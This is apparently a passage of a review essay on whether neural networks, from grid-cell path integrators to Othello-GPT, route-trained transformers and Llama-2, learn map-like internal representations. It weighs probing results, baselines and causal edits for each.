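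The Sorscher group replied that its theory already covered these results, that grids still formed when the target's width changed, and that plain bell-shaped targets could produce lattices with suitable settings. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answered that the group had tested only widths from 11 to 13 centimetres. When they tested 8 to 20 centimetres in a network of the same size, the grids were again fragile. The new code for bell-shaped targets did produce lattices, but they were square and disappeared when dropout was reduced, with no loss of accuracy in path integration. They added that they objected to prominent papers crediting path integration with a pattern that came from the choice of target, and had never objected to tuning as such.

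The critics are right on that point, since the surround is essential in the Sorscher group's own theory. Grid cells in the brain may still be involved in path integration, because the brain might satisfy constraints that most artificial networks don't. In a comment published with *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, a 2026 eLife review of the field, a reviewer distinguishes two uses of such models. Researchers who know the biological constraints can treat a network that develops grids under them as evidence about what grids are for, while researchers who know the function can use the network to help identify the constraints. The reviewer notes that critics have faulted the neural-network studies for attempting both at once.

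The real place cells the theory relies on also seem to differ from the simulated ones. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) concluded that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

The dispute also affects how to read brain-similarity scores. Some of these path-integrating networks predicted recordings from a mouse's entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. But in Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis, networks whose activity had more dimensions scored higher. A regression with more varied predictors can fit almost anything better, and other groups found the same relationship in studies of vision and hearing. The correlation makes a high score much weaker evidence of a shared code, though it doesn't prove that dimensionality explains the scores.

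### What path integration adds

Dorrell and Whittington (2026) argue in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* that path integration explains why neighbouring grid cells have shifted copies of the same lattice, which is a more specific fact than the hexagonal pattern. Shifted copies are a wasteful way to encode position alone, because every cell in the group responds identically at places one lattice period apart, so the group cannot distinguish them.

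A shared orientation, however, makes it easier to update a position. If one cell is active and the animal steps north, the next cell to fire is always the one whose lattice lies a step further north, wherever the animal is in the room. If the lattices had unrelated orientations, the network would have to learn a separate rule for each combination of active cells. Models optimized only to encode position accurately and efficiently can produce hexagonal lattices, but these fall into two groups rotated 30 degrees from each other, which nobody has seen in animals. When researchers add path integration to the task, the lattices line up.

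So the task does affect the code, even if it doesn't produce the hexagons alone. But the grid units may not be the ones that perform path integration. Dorrell and Whittington describe two studies of standard recurrent networks in which units with band-like patterns performed it, and the networks could still do it without their grid units. In mice, by contrast, a genetic change that disrupted grid cells but spared other spatial cells impaired path integration. A trained network can evidently have a convincing grid and still track its position by a different mechanism from the brain's.

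Hexagonal grids also don't indicate that a network is more accurate. *Self-motion as a structural prior* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared five small networks that had to predict place-cell activity from movement. Two, which communicated in spikes and could adjust their firing thresholds, developed hexagonal grids. A network with continuous activity developed square grids. The reported error rates imply that it was more accurate than one of the hexagonal-grid networks and less accurate than the other.

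### Grid and place cells without a spatial target

The most direct answer to the objection is to remove place cells from the target. Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026) did this in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, using a network of 2,048 units. At each step, the network receives the animal's speed, the angle the animal has just turned, and 1,024 simulated sensory signals that vary smoothly across the arena. Some of the signals are hidden, and noise disturbs the units' activity. The network has to predict all 1,024 signals at the next step. Half of its units receive the inputs directly, and half receive only the activity of other units. As in the brain, each unit can either excite or inhibit others, but not both.

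In the main run, 58 units met the usual criterion for a grid cell and 307 met the criterion for a place cell. Most of the grid-like units received no direct input. The place-like units appeared before the grid-like ones in training, just as place cells appear before grid cells in young rats. When Wang and colleagues moved the simulated animal to a maze of parallel corridors, the grid-like units' lattices broke up from corridor to corridor, much as they did in the rat experiment described earlier.

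Wang and colleagues then trained the network in 1,000 configurations, each with a different combination of noise, hidden input and rate of memory decay. They report that the two codes coexist across these configurations, which somewhat overstates the result. Place-like units appeared in nearly all of them, but grid-like patterns were more common with higher noise and did not appear when too much of the input was hidden. Wang and colleagues also lowered the threshold on the grid score from 0.3 to 0.1 for this sweep. At the lower threshold, they counted 542 grid-like units instead of 58. The sweep therefore shows that loosely periodic patterns are common, but not that all 1,000 networks developed proper grid cells.

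The number of grid-like units also varied widely by chance. Ten runs that differed only in their random starting points averaged 30 grid-like units, with a standard deviation of 19, while the number of place-like units hardly changed. When Wang and colleagues dropped the rule that each unit must either excite or inhibit, the number of grid-like units fell from 58 to 3. When they let each unit learn a constant offset to its activity, none were left. Both restrictions have a biological basis, but Wang and colleagues adopted them after a simpler design failed to produce grids.

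The model's target contains no place cells and no surround, so the researchers didn't insert the lattice by that route, which answers half of the objection well. The other half mostly remains, because the grids still depend on particular design choices and the network still has only one spacing. The model also doesn't support the claim that path integration causes the grids. Grid-like units appeared even when the network received no information about movement, apparently because successive sensory signals reveal how the animal has moved. Predicting what comes next under the right constraints seems to be enough to produce them. This is of some interest for language models, which are also trained on prediction.

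### Navigation agents and their shortcuts

A network can have a useful map without hexagonal firing patterns, so its behaviour matters too. Banino and colleagues connected their path-integrating network to a second network that controlled an agent's movements. Whenever the agent reached its goal, the second network stored a copy of the first network's activity at that spot and used this "goal code" on later trips. When the researchers replaced the goal code with one from a random location, the agent went straight to that location and circled it, as if searching for the goal. This is strong evidence that the agent used the code as a position.

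The agent also passed a simulated version of Tolman's shortcut test. It trained in a maze with only one door open, and when the researchers opened the others, it took the most direct ones. Control agents without the grid-like code did not do this reliably. Silencing the most grid-like units in the goal code lowered the average score to 126, compared with 153 for silencing other units, so the agent used the grid-like units but could still do a great deal without them. The position code is less surprising, because Banino and colleagues had trained the first network on the agent's true position.

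Wijmans and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, removed that help. They rewarded agents for reaching a goal, without training them to produce a map. The agents had no sight or touch. They sensed only their own movement and were given the goal's distance and direction from their starting point. They therefore had to rely on their memory of how they had moved, whereas an agent with vision might recognise a doorway and react to it.

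These agents reached the goal about 95% of the time in buildings they had never visited. They followed walls, detected collisions and used about 1,000 steps of past experience. To find out what an agent's memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues copied it at the end of a trip into a second agent, which then had to travel between the same two points. The second agent took shortcuts that avoided the first one's detours. The researchers also trained a separate network to draw floor plans from agents' memories, and it did better with a trained agent's memory than with an untrained agent's. The agents tended to forget places they had explored without success.

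This is better evidence for a cognitive map than most of the grid-cell results, because the agents found routes they had never taken and nobody told them to represent space. The transplant shows that the memory contains information about the layout that another agent can use, but not that the agents navigate using the particular floor plan the decoder draws. A decoder that has seen many buildings can also guess likely walls without information from the agent's memory, although the comparison with untrained agents limits how much of the result this could explain.

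Agents can also represent the positions of other agents. In *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), agents that had to predict each other's movements developed units that responded to a partner's location. Silencing 20 units sensitive to the distance between the agents impaired predictions of that distance, but silencing random units did not have the same effect.

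### Plans in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull them, so a careless push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible, and good play requires some planning. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside an agent that had learned the game from rewards alone, with no built-in model of the rules or search procedure.

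Bush and colleagues used linear probes to predict two concepts for every square of the board: the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either concept could also take the value "never". The probes predicted both much better from the agent's activations than from the visible board, which was the baseline. Together, the predictions for all the squares showed the agent's planned route and where each box would go.

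Bush and colleagues intervened on the agent in levels with a short route and a longer one. To write the longer route into the agent's plan, they added the vectors that the probes had learned for each direction to the activations at selected squares. The agent then usually followed the longer route. When it had extra time to compute before its first move, its plans became more accurate and it solved more levels.

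This comes close to what ontology identification requires, but the researchers had an advantage that is rare elsewhere. The agent's layers have the same layout as the board, with a set of activations for each square, so the researchers knew in advance where to look for facts about a given square. Because this layout was built in, the agent only had to learn what to represent at each square.

### A transformer with a map-like position code

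Transformers have no such layout, and nobody designed them with the hippocampus in mind. *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (Whittington, Warren and Behrens, 2022) nevertheless describes a close mathematical link between the two in how a network retrieves a memory.

Suppose that at each step i of a walk, a network has a position code gᵢ and observes some content xᵢ, such as the object at that location. In a simplified version of the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, the network stores each pair by adding the product of the two vectors to a memory matrix:

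M = x₁g₁ᵀ + x₂g₂ᵀ + x₃g₃ᵀ + …

To recall what is at a position with code g, it multiplies the matrix by g:

Mg = (g₁ · g)x₁ + (g₂ · g)x₂ + (g₃ · g)x₃ + …

The network sums its past observations, weighting each in proportion to the similarity between its position code and the current one. If the network has been at this position before, the object it observed there dominates the sum.

Attention in a transformer has the same form. The network compares a vector called a query with a vector called a key for each earlier item, turns the similarities into weights, and adds up a third set of vectors, called values, with those weights. If the queries and keys are position codes and the values are observations, the result is

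output = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃ + …

where the weights a come from applying the softmax function to the similarities. Softmax raises e to the power of each similarity and then scales the results so that they add up to 1. This favours the best match. With similarities of 4, 1 and 1, the first memory would make up 67% of the total in the simple version and 91% with softmax.

The link also requires an unusual position code. An ordinary transformer marks each item by its place in the sequence: first, second, third and so on. Whittington, Warren and Behrens replaced this with a code that the network updates after each action,

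new g = f(W_a g)

where f is a fixed function and the matrix W_a depends on the action a. The network learns one matrix for north, another for south and so on. This is path integration, as in the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, and after training on simulated environments, the transformer developed units that resembled grid cells and place cells.

An ordinary language model lacks this arrangement. When it reads "she walked two blocks north and then two blocks south", its position code numbers the words in order, so the last word gets a different position from the first even though the walker is back where she started. No separate signal marks "north" as an action. Its queries and keys also mix word order with meaning, whereas the modified transformer computes them from position codes alone. A language model might still work out the walker's location in its later layers and use attention to retrieve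 what she saw there. The mathematics allows this but gives no reason to expect it, because the same retrieval step would work equally well for looking up a rhyme or a closing bracket.

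## Do transformers trained on games and routes learn a map?

An ordinary transformer has no built-in code for places or actions, so any map inside it must come from training on prediction. Board games and street grids are good places to look for one because researchers know the true position at every step, and a network trained from scratch on moves or directions cannot have learned the map from written descriptions of the world.

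### A board inside a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves gives the position of every disc but not its current colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one for every square except the four in the centre, which are occupied from the start. Nothing in the input indicated that there was a board or that square C4 is next to B4. After training, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained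 network.

Memorised games can't explain this. Othello has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues trained another copy only on games that began with three of them, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the error rate of about 27% on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time, but did badly on the random network. The trained network seemed to represent the board nonlinearly.

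To test whether Othello-GPT used its representation of the board, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe reported a different colour for one disc. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed as errors. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It also reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could produce. The second result is especially good evidence that the network used the representation, because no game in training could have reached those boards.

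The evidence for a board-like geometry is weaker. When Li and colleagues plotted the probe weights for all the squares, neighbouring squares tended to lie near each other, in a warped version of the grid. But probes of the random network also produced a jumbled grid, so some of the pattern does not come from training.

### Mine and theirs

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network but labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe was right up to 99.6% of the time, compared with about 75% when the labels were "black" and "white".

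People translate between the two descriptions so easily that the difference seems trivial, but a linear probe can't make the translation. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m × t = 1. Suppose that the network stores m and t along separate directions. A linear probe then needs weights a and b and a constant c that make am + bt + c positive for every black disc and negative for every white one:

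black: a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0

white: a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0

Adding the two conditions for black gives c > 0, and adding the two for white gives c < 0, so no such probe exists. A nonlinear probe can in effect multiply m by t, which would explain why it succeeded.

The new labels also made the edits simpler. To change a disc's owner, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations, and the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the direction for "empty" erased a disc. Some attention heads, the units that carry out attention within a layer, attended only to every other move, and so to only one player's moves. This fits a network that classifies discs by owner.

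The network had represented the board all along, but in different terms from the investigators'. The researchers had two advantages that are rare in ontology identification: they had a correct label for every square, and the nonlinear probe had already shown that the network encoded the board. Even so, someone had to guess the right variable. In hindsight the guess was easy, because every Othello player has the concepts "mine" and "theirs".

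The finding holds for more than one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*) trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that they learned very similar board features.

### How much the moves give away

An accuracy of about 75% for black and white is lower than one can get without the network. Garg's baseline decoder received information about which player had placed each disc and how recently, but did not work out which discs had changed colour. It was right 80% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common answer. In Garg's tests, the linear probe for black and white scored 74%, below this baseline. The linear probe for mine and theirs scored 99% against a baseline of 81%, closing a reported 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

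As a check, Garg trained linear probes on the placement information and the activations together. The activations added 18 percentage points when the labels were "mine" and "theirs", but nothing when they were "black" and "white". The network therefore contributes almost exactly the part that requires working out the captures, and a linear probe can read that part only with the labels "mine" and "theirs".

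How well the network appears to distinguish black from white depends on the floor. If the decoder receives only the move number and the square's location, the floor falls to 0.62, and the same linear probe appears to recover a third of the headroom. A decoder that also used rough estimates of captures would raise the floor above 0.81 and make the network's achievement look smaller. This matters because Othello-GPT itself seems to rely heavily on such estimates.

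### Many small rules

A person following an Othello game updates the board after every move. Othello-GPT can't do this, because it has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. It has to work out the current board from the whole list of moves within those layers.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that earlier researchers found. It responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, and it pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right, because the opponent may well have captured along that line, but it is wrong if the capture went in another direction. The neuron also covers only one short stretch of the board.

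Singh and colleagues looked for more of these rules by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicted its neuron's activity from at most four yes-or-no questions about the game. In one of the later layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The model still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees, but much less accurately when they removed the neurons.

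In a finer test, Singh and colleagues silenced the neurons that matched just one of the reasons a move can be legal, such as a particular diagonal of discs. For squares outside the centre, the move lost at least 90% of its probability in 34% of the positions where that reason applied, compared with 8% of positions where the move was legal for a different reason. The rules affect behaviour, but the network usually has another way to reach the answer. Singh and colleagues also point to circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next, which simple rules don't capture.

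Nanda and colleagues found a similar redundancy late in the game. From about the thirtieth move on, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it finished computing the board. With few empty squares left, simpler cues may be enough to find the legal moves. Yet editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed the predicted moves as expected, so the network used the board as well.

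I don't think the local rules stop the network's board from being a map, because hundreds of crude rules can together produce an accurate board. But they make it less likely that the network has anything general to reuse, because a rule about square A4 doesn't help on another row.

### Reusing the board

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether networks trained on Othello reuse what they learned about the board in a new task. They gave every Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks on small sets of labelled games. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same board. On this measure, a transformer previously trained on Othello scored 0.70, and one without that training scored 0.71. On a second measure, giving different answers for different boards, the previously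 trained transformer did worse, scoring 0.62 against 0.84. Previous training did make networks of several other designs more consistent.

The networks tended to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to output the whole board, its predictions often had some discs wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the true board. This could make ontology identification harder, because training may give a network little reason to preserve a difference that matters to people.

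Random labels are a harsh test, though, because two boards that differ by one disc get unrelated labels, and a network with an accurate code for each square would naturally treat such boards alike. That could explain the low score for telling boards apart, but not the inconsistent answers, because those were for identical boards.

### Wandering and planning on a grid

Othello-GPT always plays on the same board, so its rules can be specific to particular squares. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) prevented this in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* by training transformers with GPT-2's design on a million four-by-four grids and giving the places new, random two-letter names in every grid. A name alone therefore gives no clue to where a place is. A walk in the training data reads like "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef".

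The foraging model learned to predict the next steps of random walks. A linear probe could read a place's coordinates from the activation vector for the place's name with an R² of 0.15 in the first layer and about 0.93 by the eighth of twelve layers. The directions for the two coordinates were almost perpendicular, like the axes on graph paper.

Baumgartner and colleagues then tested at which layer the network no longer needed the words for past movements. The network had to complete loops of four to twelve steps by naming the place where the walk began. At a chosen layer, they set the activations for all earlier direction words to zero. This reduced accuracy almost to zero in the early layers but made no difference from the eighth layer on. By then, the network had evidently transferred the information it needed from the direction words to its vectors for the places.

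The network seems to use a simple rule for short walks and a map for long ones. After two or three steps, it was always right and strongly favoured going back the way it had come, which is always a legal move. Its accuracy fell to 71% after about 11 steps, then recovered to more than 96% beyond 30 steps as the preference for turning back faded. It also predicted steps on larger, five-by-five grids with 98.3% accuracy.

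A second network learned to plan shortest paths. Its prompt contained a walk that visited all 16 places exactly once, followed by a start and a goal. It planned perfectly on new grids of the same kind. But on five-by-five grids it found only 3.6% of the paths from one edge to the opposite edge, which require four consecutive steps in the same direction, one more than a four-by-four grid allows. It also failed completely when the walk in the prompt had a different length. Its activations for places in the upper half of the grid were nearly identical to those for their mirror images in the lower half.

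When Baumgartner and colleagues trained the planner further with random walks in its prompts, it solved 78% of the edge-to-edge paths, but its method hardly changed. Both versions depended on the direction words throughout the layers, as if they recomputed the route each time and never stored the result as a position.

The foraging model's score of 0.93 has no comparable baseline. Since the names don't reveal locations, the natural baseline is a simple tally, in which steps east minus steps west gives the distance from the starting column. A probe on such tallies might also score quite well, though one could reply that keeping the tally is path integration, which is exactly what the network had to learn. The causal evidence is also incomplete. Transplanting the activation for a direction word from another walk redirected the network's next step in 97.4% of trials, but the researchers didn't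 edit the coordinates themselves.

### Taxi routes through an impossible Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections, far more than the 16 places in the grid. The researchers took the start and end points of real taxi rides and trained transformers on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths with random disturbances that imitated traffic, and random walks. Each training example listed the origin, the destination and then a series of directions such as "east".

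The networks did very well by ordinary standards. Almost every turn they predicted was legal. The shortest-path network found the shortest possible route for 97% of the new pairs of places it was tested on. A linear probe correctly identified the current intersection 91% of the time, compared with 10% for an untrained network.

The main new test compares two routes that bring a taxi to the same intersection with the same destination, so the same continuations are possible after both. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations that the network produced after the first route and checked whether it would accept every step of them after the second. The network failed for that pair of routes if it rejected any step.

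| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe for current intersection | Same continuations after different routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Disturbed shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The test is so strict that rare errors could produce low scores. If each continuation has 50 steps, each pair of routes involves 1,500 checks. A network that failed one check in 2,000 at random would then pass only 47% of the time, about as often as the random-walk network did.

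A second experiment makes random errors an unlikely explanation. Vafa and colleagues drew the street map that the random-walk network's routes implied, adding a false street only when a route couldn't otherwise fit. For comparison, they drew another map from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate, and it looked much more like Manhattan. The network's map had streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers.

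The researchers tested how the networks handled detours by replacing some of the turns they chose with other legal turns. With 1% of turns replaced, the shortest-path network's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and with 10% replaced it fell to 8%. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 74% of the time with three-quarters of its turns replaced. In Tolman's terms, the shortest-path network had something close to a strip map, which stops working when the route is blocked.

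Li and colleagues trained one version of Othello-GPT on random games and another on championship games, and the two performed very differently on the same tests. The random-game version scored 0.98 for treating different move sequences that led to the same board alike, while the championship version scored 0.00. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of the moves with other legal ones, the random-game version completed 97% of games legally and the championship version only 5%. Nonlinear probes of the championship version had been right about 90% of the time, so high probe accuracy did little to predict how badly it would handle unusual games.

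### Orbits without gravity

A world model represents the state of an environment and how it changes. In the clearest example of prediction without the expected world model, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999. The simulations followed Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between a planet and its star is

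F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The researchers then trained the network further to output the force on each planet, but its estimates were poor even for our own solar system. They repeated the exercise with 10,000 solar systems and used a program that searches for formulas to summarise the network's outputs. On five different samples, the program found five different nonsensical laws, including one that made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The program found Newton's law every time when it was applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, relative positions and velocities.

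That comparison is somewhat unfair. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, which the transformer would have had to infer from the planet's positions. These hardly depend on its mass when the star is much heavier. But that difficulty doesn't explain why three of the five formulas don't include distance.

The network may have had a different model that was good enough for prediction. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and his description predicts positions very well. The follow-up study *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) uses this contrast and focuses on why gravity failed to emerge. Vafa and colleagues mention one earlier network that did recover the law of gravitation from orbits, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it. If an AI can predict accurately using something like Kepler's ellipses, overseers who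 search it for forces will find none, however good their probes are.

### The five tests

The table applies the five tests for a cognitive map to the main networks.

| Network | Decodable beyond the floor | Independent of route | Edits change behaviour | Carries over to new contents | Unseen inferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT, random games | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, little reuse in new tasks | Yes, even on impossible boards |
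| Othello-GPT, championship games | Unclear, no floor for these games | No | Not tested | Not tested | No, fails after unusual moves |
| Grid, random walks | Probably | Yes, from the middle layers | Partly, for directions only | Yes, new names and larger grids | Yes, completes loops |
| Grid, shortest paths | Doubtful, mirror images overlap | No | Not tested | New names only | Only for familiar path lengths |
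| Taxi, shortest paths | Probably, no floor | No | Not tested | Not tested | New routes, but not detours |
| Taxi, random walks | Probably, no floor | About half the time | Not tested | Not tested | Yes, most detours |
| Orbits | Not probed | Not tested | Not tested | Positions in new systems | No, wrong forces |

Othello-GPT and the foraging model are the two best cases for a map. Only Othello-GPT passes the test of edits outright, and only the foraging model clearly carries its structure over to new contents. A single network that passed all five tests would be much better evidence than either.

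### Which training data favour a map?

In all three comparisons, undirected data produced the better map: random games did better than championship games, and random walks did better than shortest paths on both the small grids and the streets of Manhattan. A plausible reason is that a random walk reaches the same place by many routes, and what can happen next depends only on the place. The most efficient way to predict the next step is then to work out the current location. A shortest path reaches each place from few directions and never shows what happens after a wrong turn. A network can predict it well using patterns specific to the route, much as the successor representation reflects an animal's habits as well as the layout of the rooms.

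None of the comparisons isolates this cause. Li and colleagues had nearly 180 times as many random games as championship games to train on. In the taxi study, the random-walk network had about 39 times as much text as the shortest-path network and was also much larger. On the small grids, the foraging model learned from every step of every walk, while the planners learned only from the short answers at the end of each prompt.

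The taxi study includes a partial control. The network trained on disturbed shortest paths was as large as the random-walk network and had 14 times as much training text as the plain shortest-path network. It handled detours no better than the plain shortest-path network and was no better at recognising that two routes had reached the same place. More data of the same kind evidently didn't help much, so I think the variety of routes is the better explanation.

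People usually write for a purpose, as champions play to win, so training on human writing should favour learning habits over learning a map. But human writing is also varied. Travel guides, news reports and family letters mention the same cities in many different contexts, and storing where those cities are may be an efficient way for a network to predict all of these texts.

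## Do language models hold a map of the Earth or only word associations?

Many texts that mention Lyon also mention the Rhône, Burgundy or the train to Paris, but most don't give its coordinates. A network that learns to predict such texts could learn a map of France, or only which words tend to appear together. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) argued that language models learn a map. They fed the names of 39,585 places into Llama-2, a family of language models from 2023, and recorded the activation vector at the last token of each name. They then fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from these vectors. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City, and for dates, such as the year a historical figure died.

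For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the probes reached an R² of 0.91 for places around the world and 0.86 for places in the United States, but only 0.36 for places within New York City. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better. The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off.

Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that such scores could be misleading. A network might have a separate direction for membership of each country and none for latitude. A probe could then multiply each membership by that country's average latitude and add up the results. It would place every French town at France's average latitude, and the geography would come entirely from the labels used to fit the probe.

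To check, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when fitting the probes, then tested them on places in that country. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For the largest model, leaving out a place's country raised this error from 0.07 to 0.16. Leaving out a New York borough raised it from 0.26 to 0.43, which is close to chance. The probes usually got a missing country's position relative to other countries right, but not its absolute position. They took this as weak evidence that the network had learned an arrangement of places, while the probe had memorised how to convert that arrangement into latitude and longitude.

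They also found single neurons that tracked location or date. When they set one date neuron in the smallest model to different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a famous song, film or book came out. This is causal evidence that the model uses its representation of dates, but it doesn't show whether the model uses latitude.

### What spelling gives away

Garg set a baseline for these probes by fitting decoders to spelling alone, using counts of the two- to four-character sequences in each name.

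| What the probe predicted | Spelling floor | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B | Headroom recovered (7B, 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 70%, 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 63%, 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | None, 4% |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 46%, 58% |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 75%, 86% |
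| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 21%, 54% |

For world and American places, the activations clearly contain more information about location than the spelling does. For New York City they may not, because the larger model's score is within the floor's margin of error (0.29 to 0.37) and the smaller model's score is below it. Many of the city's place names contain a borough or a number, from which a decoder can roughly estimate the location. These scores therefore can't confirm Gurnee and Tegmark's suggestion that large enough models might form detailed maps of individual cities.

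### Vectors that never read a sentence

Word associations are a stronger alternative to the map explanation than spelling, which is a fairly weak one. In *World Properties without World Models*, Elan Barenholtz repeated the analysis with static word embeddings instead of Llama-2's activations, averaging the vectors of the words in each name. The R² was 0.50 with GloVe, 0.56 with Word2Vec and 0.59 with fastText, so these averages did no better than Garg's character counts.

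With averaging, however, the vector for "Cambridge" mixes the English city with the one in Massachusetts, and the vector for "St. Peter's Basilica" blends a saint with a type of building. To avoid this, Barenholtz also used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own fixed vector, based on the words around links to the article and the other articles it is linked with. The table compares the methods on the places that have a Wikipedia2Vec vector.

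| Source of the vectors | R² (latitude, longitude) | Correlation within countries (latitude, longitude) | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48, 0.55 | 0.07, 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61, 0.66 | 0.13, 0.09 | 2,879 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per place | 0.79, 0.79 | 0.25, 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B activations | 0.77, 0.81 | 0.21, 0.13 | 1,192 km |
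| Llama-2-7B activations | 0.89, 0.90 | 0.36, 0.24 | 758 km |

Llama-2-7B recovers only about half of the headroom when the place vectors are the floor. This floor is demanding because someone has already worked out which place each name refers to, whereas Llama-2 has to do this itself. The place vectors also come from Wikipedia, where Gurnee and Tegmark found their world places. The vectors show that fixed associations can contain this much geographic information, but comparing them with a language model isn't fair.

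The place vectors and Pythia, an older and smaller language model, have the same R², but Pythia's median error is less than half that of the place vectors. R² squares the errors, so a few predictions on the wrong continent can cancel out the benefit of many good ones. Pythia is usually closer, but it must also make more very large errors.

Barenholtz also looked for words that might carry the signal. The vectors for eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", while those for western places were closer to "ucla" and "purdue", the names of two American universities. The vectors for southern places were closer to "mozambican" and "dengue". A probe can estimate location fairly well from such associations, although none of these words is a coordinate.

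### Why a score of 0.9 can mean knowing the country

Suppose that the latitudes of all places have a standard deviation of 25 degrees, and that latitudes within a typical country have a standard deviation of 5 degrees. A predictor that always gives the average latitude of the right country then scores

R² = 1 − 5² / 25² = 0.96

although it can't tell whether Marseille is north or south of Lille. The standard deviations are invented, but the result is realistic. When Barenholtz gave a predictor the true country of each place and nothing else, it scored 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude.

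Llama-2-7B scores lower than this, so the probe must put some places in the wrong country. When Barenholtz replaced each of its predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country, the R² for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93, even though this removed all detail within countries. The paper concludes that the language models' advantage comes mostly from sorting places by country, and that every representation orders places poorly within countries.

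One of the paper's own analyses found more local geography in Llama-2. Barenholtz removed everything from the model's activations that a linear model could predict from the country, then fitted a new probe to what was left. Within countries, its predictions correlated 0.55 with latitude and 0.53 with longitude, compared with 0.35 and 0.23 for the original probe. A probe fitted to the whole world reduces the largest errors first, and those are between countries, so it may miss local detail that the activations contain. Also removing what a linear model could predict from the static vectors lowered the correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 therefore has some local geography that a linear model can't find in the static vectors.

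Other probing results need the same check for country. *There is a globe in your LLM* (jacob_drori, 2024) fitted probes to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to predict landmarks' three-dimensional positions on a globe, with an average error of 535 miles. But the analysis left out about 7,000 landmarks because the model couldn't identify their countries.

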